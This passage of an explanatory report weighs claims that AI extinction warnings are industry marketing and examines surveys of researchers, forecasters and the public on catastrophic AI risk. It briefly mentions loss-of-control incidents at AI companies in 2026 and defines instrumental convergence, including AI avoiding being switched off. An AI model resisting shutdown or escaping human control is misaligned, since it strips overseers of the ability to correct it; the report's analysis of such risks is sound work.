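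Others think the purpose is to influence the law. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives instead talk about a possible future catastrophe, which Kayser-Bril thinks makes current harms look small. He notes that European Commission documents from 2021 didn't mention the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but that the Commission's president was repeating the extinction warning by September 2023 and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI law. The sequence fits his theory, but ChatGPT had come out in the meantime and could have changed politicians' minds without any industry strategy.

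The argument that AI companies want regulation that shuts out rivals, a form of regulatory capture, has supporters on both left and right. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Matt Stoller (2026) warns against letting the people who build AI decide how governments control it. The conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway, quoted in *Mollie Hemingway* (LaChance, 2026), says companies want to "keep anybody else out for decades to come".

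Whether a rule shuts out rivals depends on which companies it burdens most. Suppose that safety tests cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $100 million, so the larger company could gain an advantage. A limit on only the most advanced models would instead hurt the leaders most, because rivals could catch up while the leaders were held back. A limit that also stopped rivals from catching up could protect the leaders' position. A company's support for "regulation" is therefore weak evidence of its motives unless we know which rule it supports.

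### Philip Ball and Talking Points Memo

In October 2026, after Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself had imposed the story of extinction. He focuses more on whom the public treats as an expert than on sales. He complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. In Ball's account, companies have exploited old stories about intelligent machines and spread a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He suspects that they now believe the myth themselves.

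His point about expertise is fair, since training a language model doesn't qualify anyone to predict human extinction. But his own examples weaken the claim that the story came from the industry. He cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's repeated warnings, and neither man ran an AI company. The industry could still have spread an idea it didn't invent, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

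Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, found it bizarre that the industry calls AI essential and inevitable while also saying that it might exterminate everyone within a few years. In the site's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published on 6 October 2026, he pointed out that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) are common among both the people developing AI and those warning about it. He called them the "REL nexus".

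This overlap makes agreement between executives and campaigners weaker evidence than it looks. But it also means that executives believe the warnings, and so have a reason besides marketing to issue them.

### Replies to the marketing argument

Scott Alexander (2026), a well-known rationalist blogger defending his own side, gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that much of the alarm is older than the companies. In 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in a podcast interview that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. This is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fear to sell Claude, but it can't show why Anthropic talks about the danger today, because a company may repeat a sincere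 belief more often when that is good for business.

People who quit AI companies have less to gain from warning about AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon also left shares behind. Former employees may still gain fame or a job at a non-profit, but they have little reason to raise the value of a company whose shares they have given up.

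Alexander also says that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. He cites a survey of mostly academic researchers, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This shows that plenty of outsiders are worried, but not that they are as worried as insiders. Alexander adds that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his financial interests should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason.

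Coxon described executives as sounding less frightened in public than in private, the opposite of what we would expect if their warnings were marketing. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear. But he is only one witness, and he wanted readers to take the danger seriously.

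The election spending is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies all talk about extinction in order to get regulated. If they did, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would have little reason to help fund a network that opposes strict rules. That network's allies accuse "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. However, Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI's public position may differ from his.

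The suspicion is therefore more plausible about Anthropic than about the industry as a whole. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, backs stronger safeguards, and took early investment from major donors to AI safety. It has said that effective governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Amodei's pacing plan could cost Anthropic a great deal, but nobody can calculate how much until the limits are specific.

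Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many safety advocates may be "too cozy" with AI companies and reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them, though he said advocates aren't raising the alarm to help the companies. On this view, closeness to the industry would make the warnings milder.

People can also reject the extinction forecast without believing it is an advertisement. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but he values Coxon's thread for showing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. The computer scientist Cal Newport blames the companies' "ideological commitments to superintelligence".

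### What a funding link can show

A donor can pay someone to adopt a view, or pay someone who already holds it to say it more often. The first is a reason to doubt the person's sincerity. In the second case the belief is sincere, but the public hears it more often because of the money.

Suppose that 50 creators fear an AI catastrophe, 50 think the fear is silly, and each makes one video a month. A donor then pays each of the first 50 to make four extra videos a month. The worried creators now make 250 videos a month and the dismissive ones still make 50, although nobody has changed their mind. Donors on the other side could produce the opposite result just as easily. Andreessen and Horowitz already disliked regulation before they gave $50 million to a super PAC, but the money makes that opinion much more prominent.

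Sponsors may not need presenters who share their views. Hank Green, the host of SciShow, did a paid post for the channel with ControlAI, which gave the group access to his audience. Yet he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Counting the post as another expert endorsement of the claim that AI poses an extinction risk would be a mistake.

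Money can also influence people without changing what they believe. A researcher who depends on one donor may avoid questions that the donor dislikes, and an employee with valuable shares may keep doubts private. To detect this, a reader can compare what a person said before and after the money arrived, check whether the funder approved the script, and look for people without the same funding who reached the same conclusion. Publishing something that hurts the funder's case is evidence of a grant recipient's independence.

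Such results need a second look, though. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible AI concerns. This seems to go against the group's interest, but it also supports the case for paying marketers to raise awareness. The finding may still be accurate, so the funding link is a reason to check the evidence rather than dismiss it.

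### How to find out who paid

To find out who paid for a video, a reader can first check the paid-promotion label, the description and any spoken thanks to a sponsor. American rules require creators to disclose payments for endorsements, but some don't. The reader can then look up who funds the sponsor. Large foundations often publish their grants, and American non-profits file annual tax returns that anyone can read. These returns list income, spending and many of the grants the non-profit made, but the public versions usually omit donors' names.

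A poll should name the organisation that commissioned it as well as the company that asked the questions. If a news story names only the polling company, the original report usually gives the client and the exact wording. Research papers tend to disclose funding near the end, under "acknowledgements", "funding" or "competing interests". For example, the paper by Bristow and colleagues states that a British government research agency supported one of its three authors. If a think tank's report has no such statement, the think tank's annual accounts or list of donors may help.

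American political advertisements normally name the committee that paid for them, and searching for that name on the FEC's website brings up the committee's donors and spending. Transformer's tracker links each large donation to the original filing, so readers can check the donations without having to trust Transformer, which has its own ties to AI safety donors. The writer Molly White created another tracker, Tech Influence Watch.

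These records have gaps. Committees file at intervals, so the latest donations may not appear until after people have voted. A committee can also pay a company that then pays somebody else. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, has complained to the FEC that two committees in Leading the Future's network sent more than 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. Bot Mutiny puts the amount at more than $30 million. Those committees' donors are still on record, but if some of the money went to influencers, the filings wouldn't show which ones.

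## What do AI researchers think about the risks?

The best-known survey of AI researchers is run by AI Impacts, which is funded partly by donors who fear an AI catastrophe, including Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. In 2023 its median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similar loss of human power at 5%. The following year, researchers at University College London asked a different sample what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of such an outcome at 5% and still worry more about other risks.

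### A 5% chance of catastrophe

Between 5 and 24 October 2023, AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal. Only some of them were given the most general question about catastrophe, which asked how likely they thought it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kauk, who later put the same question to chatbots.

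The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would produce exactly this median and mean. The real answers were just as scattered, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, which made a wide disagreement sound like a shared estimate. They also left out that the question covered outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose their power, so the figure for extinction alone could be lower.

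Small changes in wording affected the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned other respondents a version that named a cause, the inability of humans to control advanced AI systems. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the random assignment makes wording the most likely explanation. The availability heuristic may explain the effect, since a specific story is easier to picture than a vague possibility.

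AI Impacts also asked about dangers other than extinction. More than half of the respondents thought that six scenarios, including false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

### The 3% who named existential risk

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by a UCL team. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. One question, worded to avoid suggesting any particular risk, was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people whose surveys the team analysed, 3,718 wrote an answer. The team sorted these answers into 51 categories, giving each answer up to three labels.

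About 126 respondents (3.4%) cited existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The next most common were the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%), general effects on society (5.2%), hype (5.1%) and bias (4.5%). One respondent worried about people who see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

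No worry got more than 11%, so a share of 3.4% is not as small as it sounds. The share also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. The team put a fear that AI won't share human values under "alignment and control" and a fear that humans will lose their agency under "disempowerment". Adding up the labels that fit each of the five kinds of concern in the first section gives more even shares.

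| Kind of concern | Labels used by O’Donovan and colleagues | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and extinction | Alignment and control (4.0%); existential risk (3.4%); disempowerment (1.0%) | Up to 8.4% |
| Deliberate misuse | Malicious use (10.6%) | 10.6% |
| Jobs and economic power | Jobs (7.1%); power concentration (3.9%); inequality (3.8%) | Up to 14.8% |
| False information and fraud | Misinformation (8.8%); manipulation (1.9%); fraud (0.9%) | Up to 11.6% |
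| Discrimination and surveillance | Bias (4.5%); privacy (4.0%) | Up to 8.5% |

The totals are upper limits because a single answer may have received two of the labels. The table leaves out the 9.9% for misuse because that category covers both criminals and careless users. Including it would raise the total for deliberate misuse to as much as 20.5%.

By this count, AI researchers were about as likely to name loss of control or extinction as to name discrimination or surveillance. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on long-term risks. The figure does show that most researchers think first of something else, but the same is true of every other worry on the list.

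People's answers varied with their expectations about the technology. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% of those who didn't. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%). Researchers in companies named hype more often than those in universities did, and hardly ever mentioned environmental damage.

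### How both results can be true

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will end human civilisation and be almost certain that it will fill the next election with fake videos. This researcher may well name fake videos as their biggest worry. If every AI researcher answered this way, a survey asking for the probability of extinction would have a median answer of 5%, but nobody would mention extinction in a survey asking only for their biggest worry.

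Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at only 1% might still name it as a main concern, because it would be so much worse than anything else. Their probability estimate alone doesn't show how much the risk matters to them.

In the terms used earlier, the AI Impacts question measures something closer to prompted agreement, because the survey named the risk and respondents reacted to it. The UCL question measures both unprompted mention and priority, because respondents had to think of the worry themselves and could name only one.

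The difference between the two surveys is still striking. At least 38% of the AI Impacts respondents gave a 10% chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction. If the people in the UCL sample held the same views, fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction that likely named it as their main worry. Perhaps many people who give a 10% chance don't feel it as a real danger, or they do but think fraud or unemployment deserves more of their attention. Asking the same people both questions, and having them explain their answers, would help distinguish between these explanations.

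The surveys also sampled different groups. AI Impacts contacted authors at a few highly selective venues, while UCL also included social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool. About three quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. These differences might explain part of the gap, but it could exist even if the samples were alike.

Many researchers are both hopeful and worried about AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet about half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of their respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. They also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high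 benefits. Labelling researchers as either "doomers" or "optimists" would therefore misdescribe many of them.

### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the AI Impacts survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis before giving a number.

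Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without any description of how it would happen, and that such speculation distracts from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts hadn't recruited from the main conferences on AI ethics.

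Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She didn't want this to crowd out other questions but thought there should be at least one survey about it. She responded to the suspicion that her funders had influenced the questions by pointing out that she had written a detailed piece on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. She also said that beliefs within AI Impacts varied more than people assume.

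Dietterich's point about assumptions doesn't apply to the question behind the 5% figure, which is about "future AI advances" and doesn't require respondents to assume that superhuman machines will exist. A respondent who thought them impossible could answer 0%, and some did. The difference between the two wordings does support his doubt about how carefully respondents analysed the risk, because people with a well-worked-out estimate shouldn't double it when someone mentions a cause. But the same result is a problem for van Erven, since adding a mechanism made respondents more worried.

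Experts gave probabilities ranging from 0% to 70%, which shows a great deal of disagreement. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking experts for probabilities reveals little about how much they disagree, but the answers did reveal it, and journalists left it out by reporting only the median.

The UCL question is also slanted. It asks for "one thing" and so leaves out a researcher's other worries. Someone who was very afraid of both fraud and extinction could appear in the results as caring only about fraud. The UCL team isn't neutral either. They describe existential risks as speculative and recommend that policymakers concentrate on risks that already concern the public. Neither the team's views nor AI Impacts' funding makes the survey numbers wrong.

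### The people who didn't answer

In both surveys, most of the people invited did not respond. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 14% responded. This creates a risk of non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not.

Among respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5% to about 91%. Of every 100 people invited, 14 answered, and about 5 of them gave at least 10%. The low figure assumes that none of the 86 who didn't answer would have given 10% or more, and the high figure (5 + 86) assumes that all of them would have. In general, if a fraction *r* of the people invited respond, and a fraction *p* of respondents hold some view, the true share lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

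The range is always as wide as the share of people who didn't answer, so inviting ten times as many researchers would not narrow it if the response rate stayed the same. A poll's usual margin of error would be only two or three percentage points here, but it covers only chance differences between random samples and doesn't account for people who refuse to answer.

The UCL survey does worse on this test. Its published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started, but only 5.3% of the people invited finished, and only 3.7% wrote an answer to the question about their main worry. Because the rest didn't answer that question, the share of all 99,516 invitees who would have named existential risk could be anywhere between 0.1% and 96%. Anyone who dismisses the 5% estimate because few people responded has to dismiss the UCL survey's 3% as well.

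The exact percentages are unreliable because researchers who didn't respond may hold different views, but the difference would have to be very large to overturn either finding. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give at least a 10% chance, the overall share would be 22% instead of 38%. If they were 50% more likely, it would be 54%. They would have to be about seven times less likely to bring it below 10%. For the UCL result, if non-respondents were three times as likely as respondents to name existential risk, the total would rise to about 10%, which is still a small minority.

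The direction of the bias is unclear. Dietterich's refusal suggests that people who dislike talk of extinction may have declined the AI Impacts survey, which would make the results too alarming. But Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She guessed that respondents were more likely to be junior researchers, or people keen to make their voices heard. Both AI enthusiasts and people who fear AI could fit that description.

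A survey team could reduce the uncertainty by following up with a small random sample of the people who didn't reply. Suppose AI Impacts had picked 200 of them, phoned until 140 answered, and used those answers to represent the 70% of nonrespondents who would answer if phoned. The views of only about 26% of the original list would then be unknown, instead of 86%. This would cost less than emailing another 20,000 people and be far more informative.

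### Do people who know the arguments worry more?

Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts examined whether people who worry less about catastrophe have heard the arguments for worrying. He emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning or a peer-reviewed paper, and 111 replied, about 10%. Of those, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to do certain things, such as gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with concepts like this.

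Field's survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether people learned the arguments before or after they began to worry. Sceptics might worry more if they knew the arguments, but people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject, and those who find it silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. His sample also included AI safety researchers, who need the vocabulary for their job.

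The 78% figure also needs careful interpretation, because respondents were agreeing with a statement put to them. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could still agree because they think a few people should be checking.

Field's results suggest that many AI researchers have never studied the case for catastrophe, contrary to the common view that they have weighed it and either accepted or rejected it. Their estimates may still be sound, since they know how AI systems behave, but someone who reads "researchers put the risk at 5%" would probably assume that more thought went into the number.

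### Experts against trained forecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but their training doesn't include forecasting. "Superforecasters" are people who have repeatedly made unusually accurate predictions about world events, often without specialist knowledge. In 2022, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute brought the two groups together in a tournament. Participants estimated the risk from several threats to humanity, then debated in teams, trying to persuade one another.

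AI experts and superforecasters remained far apart. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Individuals differed much more. Even excluding the most extreme answers and answers of exactly zero, estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

The institute then held a longer debate with a smaller group, which is probably the project that Koçak and colleagues mention. The concerned side's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned estimate was still well over 100 times the sceptical one.

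Neither group is obviously more likely to be right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and no one has a track record of predicting human extinction. Knowing how often past governments fell or wars broke out may not help much with a technology that has no precedent. The experts had chosen to spend months on a tournament about existential risk, and some had probably entered the field because the risk worried them, so some people might trust the superforecasters more.

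Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

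The answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The median expert also attributed about two thirds of all the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI in the fast scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one.

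These estimates don't account for how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP*, a post from the panel's launch, gave average probabilities of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for the middle scenario. If the risk in the middle scenario is between the risks in the other two, the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 4% to 8%. This range is rough because it combines averages with medians, and because a reader argued that the post misreported the answers about the scenarios.

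Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Both expert groups most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack, or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. So the low extinction estimates in the tournament probably didn't come from general optimism. Superforecasters seem to think that serious harm is likely, but that going from there to extinction is a very large step. Some forecasters in LEAP expected earlier disasters to force governments to act before a catastrophe could kill 10% of the population.

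*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the panel's first results, attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between members and the rest to each member's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting about the arrival of superintelligence, which is a reason to doubt that executives speak for the field. The executives could still be right, since the panel has itself been too cautious. Its median expert expected the best AI system of 2026 to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from results after the survey closed that this was a substantial underestimate.

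### Have researchers become more worried?

The AI Impacts and UCL surveys measured opinion in October 2023 and the summer of 2024. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and almost every survey in this section predates the loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

The median didn't change after ChatGPT came out. It was also 5% when AI Impacts asked its general question in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release. Expectations about AI's abilities have changed more recently. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in LEAP's eighth round, in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. People who now expect faster progress should also expect more risk, given the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios. But a larger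 impact can be a good one, so this is indirect evidence of growing fear.

Researchers' views on the pace of development might be a better sign. In the UCL survey, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). In a new survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 7 November 2026).

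The 40% and over-50% figures come from different questions, so they can't be compared directly. Someone can oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" and be content with the present speed, so the share who wanted a slowdown in 2024 was probably below 40%, which would make the change look even larger. But the new survey's result also depends on who was asked. A random sample of 5,000 conference authors and a poll of 50 people at a safety workshop could both produce the headline, and only the first would show that opinion across the field had changed. Anyone who quotes the figure should also give the number of respondents, the question wording and the response rate.

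A study that used a different method, described by MIT Sloan, also points to serious concern. It was a Delphi study of 272 experts from several countries, in which experts give their judgments, see a summary of the others' answers and can then revise their own. They rated catastrophic risks from AI far above the levels that societies normally tolerate from other hazards. Those levels are very low, since people don't accept even a small chance of a disaster that kills thousands, so an expert could agree with the finding and still think an AI catastrophe very unlikely. Seeing the group's answers can also lead experts to agree out of deference, although it may equally help them notice their mistakes.

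### How experts compare with the public and with officials

AI researchers differ from the public more in their hopes than in their fears. In an April 2025 report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 56% of the 1,013 AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the US public. Both groups wanted more regulation. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms, the top three were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had picked the same three from a similar list a year earlier.

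The people who would have to respond to an AI disaster seem at least as worried as researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). According to the accompanying announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept while continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

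Each respondent compared their estimate of the risk with their own limit, so the 61% do not necessarily expect a catastrophe. An official who would accept no more than a 1% chance belongs to the 61% whether they think the chance is 1% or 50%. The result shows that many practitioners consider the current risk too high to accept for the sake of staying ahead, which is more relevant to policy than a probability alone. But only 111 people took part, and practitioners with an interest in AI were probably more willing to do so. The survey closed before the summer's incidents, which its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure would have influenced the answers.

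Foreign policy specialists have a related worry, that nobody will be able to manage whatever happens with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, asked 350 of them about AI in 2035. CFR reports that more than 80% expected the governance of AI to be fragmented, and only 5% expected regulators and courts to keep up. They disagreed on most other questions. These specialists know how governments behave but have no special knowledge of whether AI systems will escape control, and the survey doesn't suggest that they expect this to happen.

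### Groups that selected themselves

The surveys discussed so far all tried to reach people regardless of their views, though those who replied may not have been representative. Other evidence comes from people who came together because they already shared a concern.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for AI safety leaders asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained of an echo chamber effect. The commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, told them to read memos by some of its most central figures, polled them, and then reported the results as the views of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that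 the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

A table of the estimates shows how much depends on who answers.

| Group | Fieldwork | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI venues | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts in the forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
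| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | About 0.4% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if it is rapid |
| AI safety leaders at a summit | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable because the outcomes and deadlines differ. But the safety leaders and the conference authors considered almost the same outcome, and the safety leaders' median was five times as high, even though only their question set a deadline. A journalist who called both groups "AI experts" could accurately report a risk of either 5% or 25%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is the opinion of one member of a group like the safety leaders.

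Employees of AI companies have more direct knowledge of the latest systems than most academics do. In July 2026, many of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI that automates AI research. If AI systems can improve their successors, progress might speed up very suddenly, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. The signatories saw a "real risk" that AI's abilities would outpace people's ability to understand or control them.

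The letter called for tools to pace development but not for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague, which probably helped it attract signatories with different views. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to make it widely known that coordination might become necessary. Laura Weidinger wrote that if AI really will change the world as much as electricity did, people should be intentional about how they introduce it. She did not predict extinction, so a headline saying that more than 1,000 insiders fear the end of humanity would misrepresent her.

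On 28 July, akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved a copy of the list, which had 1,134 signatories. Almost a quarter of them (267) were anonymous. The total rose to 1,171 a day later and eventually reached 1,386. Anonymity may have protected people who feared for their jobs, but it also means outsiders can't check who the anonymous signatories are or how many of them work on anything related to safety.

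The total is impressive, but interpreting it requires knowing how many people could have signed. If the companies involved employed, say, 20,000 people between them, the signatories would be about 7% of the staff, and the formula for non-response would put the share who agree with the statement anywhere from 7% to 100%. Many of the rest may never have seen it, may have agreed but worried about their careers, or may have thought it wrong, and an open letter doesn't record disagreement. The list does establish a minimum level of concern, since more than a thousand people who make their living from advanced AI were willing to sign a warning that it could get beyond human control.

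## What does the public fear, and how much does it matter to them?

In a poll published on 30 September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In another poll, taken about four months earlier, only 6% of American voters counted AI among their two most important issues. The first figure measures how many people express concern when asked about the threat, and the second measures how many treat AI as a priority, so both can be accurate, as with the surveys of AI researchers.

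### What Americans said in September 2026

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults. It combines the 38% who were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. At least a quarter of Americans must therefore have been concerned about survival but more worried about human misuse (73% + 52% − 100% = 25%).

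Two weeks earlier, the news site POLITICO had commissioned a poll from Public First, a London polling company with the same name as the American political network described above. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain and 20% who saw a significant risk. About half believed that AI leaders who give such warnings mean them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

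Between 24 and 28 September, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Of those surveyed, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

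Few people wanted to halt the technology altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

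### How wording changes the answer

The POLITICO headline depends on counting people who answered "moderate" among those who see a risk that AI will destroy humanity. Without them, the share falls from 63% to 37%. Someone who chose "moderate" might mean a 30% chance or a 2% chance, or might be avoiding both ends of the scale.

Questions about concern are ambiguous in a different way, because people may report either how worried they are, given how unlikely they think extinction is, or how bad extinction would be. Quinnipiac's wording makes it especially easy to say yes, because "could potentially" covers even remote possibilities. It also doesn't exclude human misuse, so the 73% might include people who fear terrorists with AI-designed germs.

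Polls that ask how likely people think an AI catastrophe is give conflicting results. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The fear is unlikely to have halved in those eight months, when other polls showed Americans becoming more negative about AI. "Destroy humanity" may sound broader than "go extinct", since it could describe a ruined civilisation with survivors. The two polls also sampled different populations.

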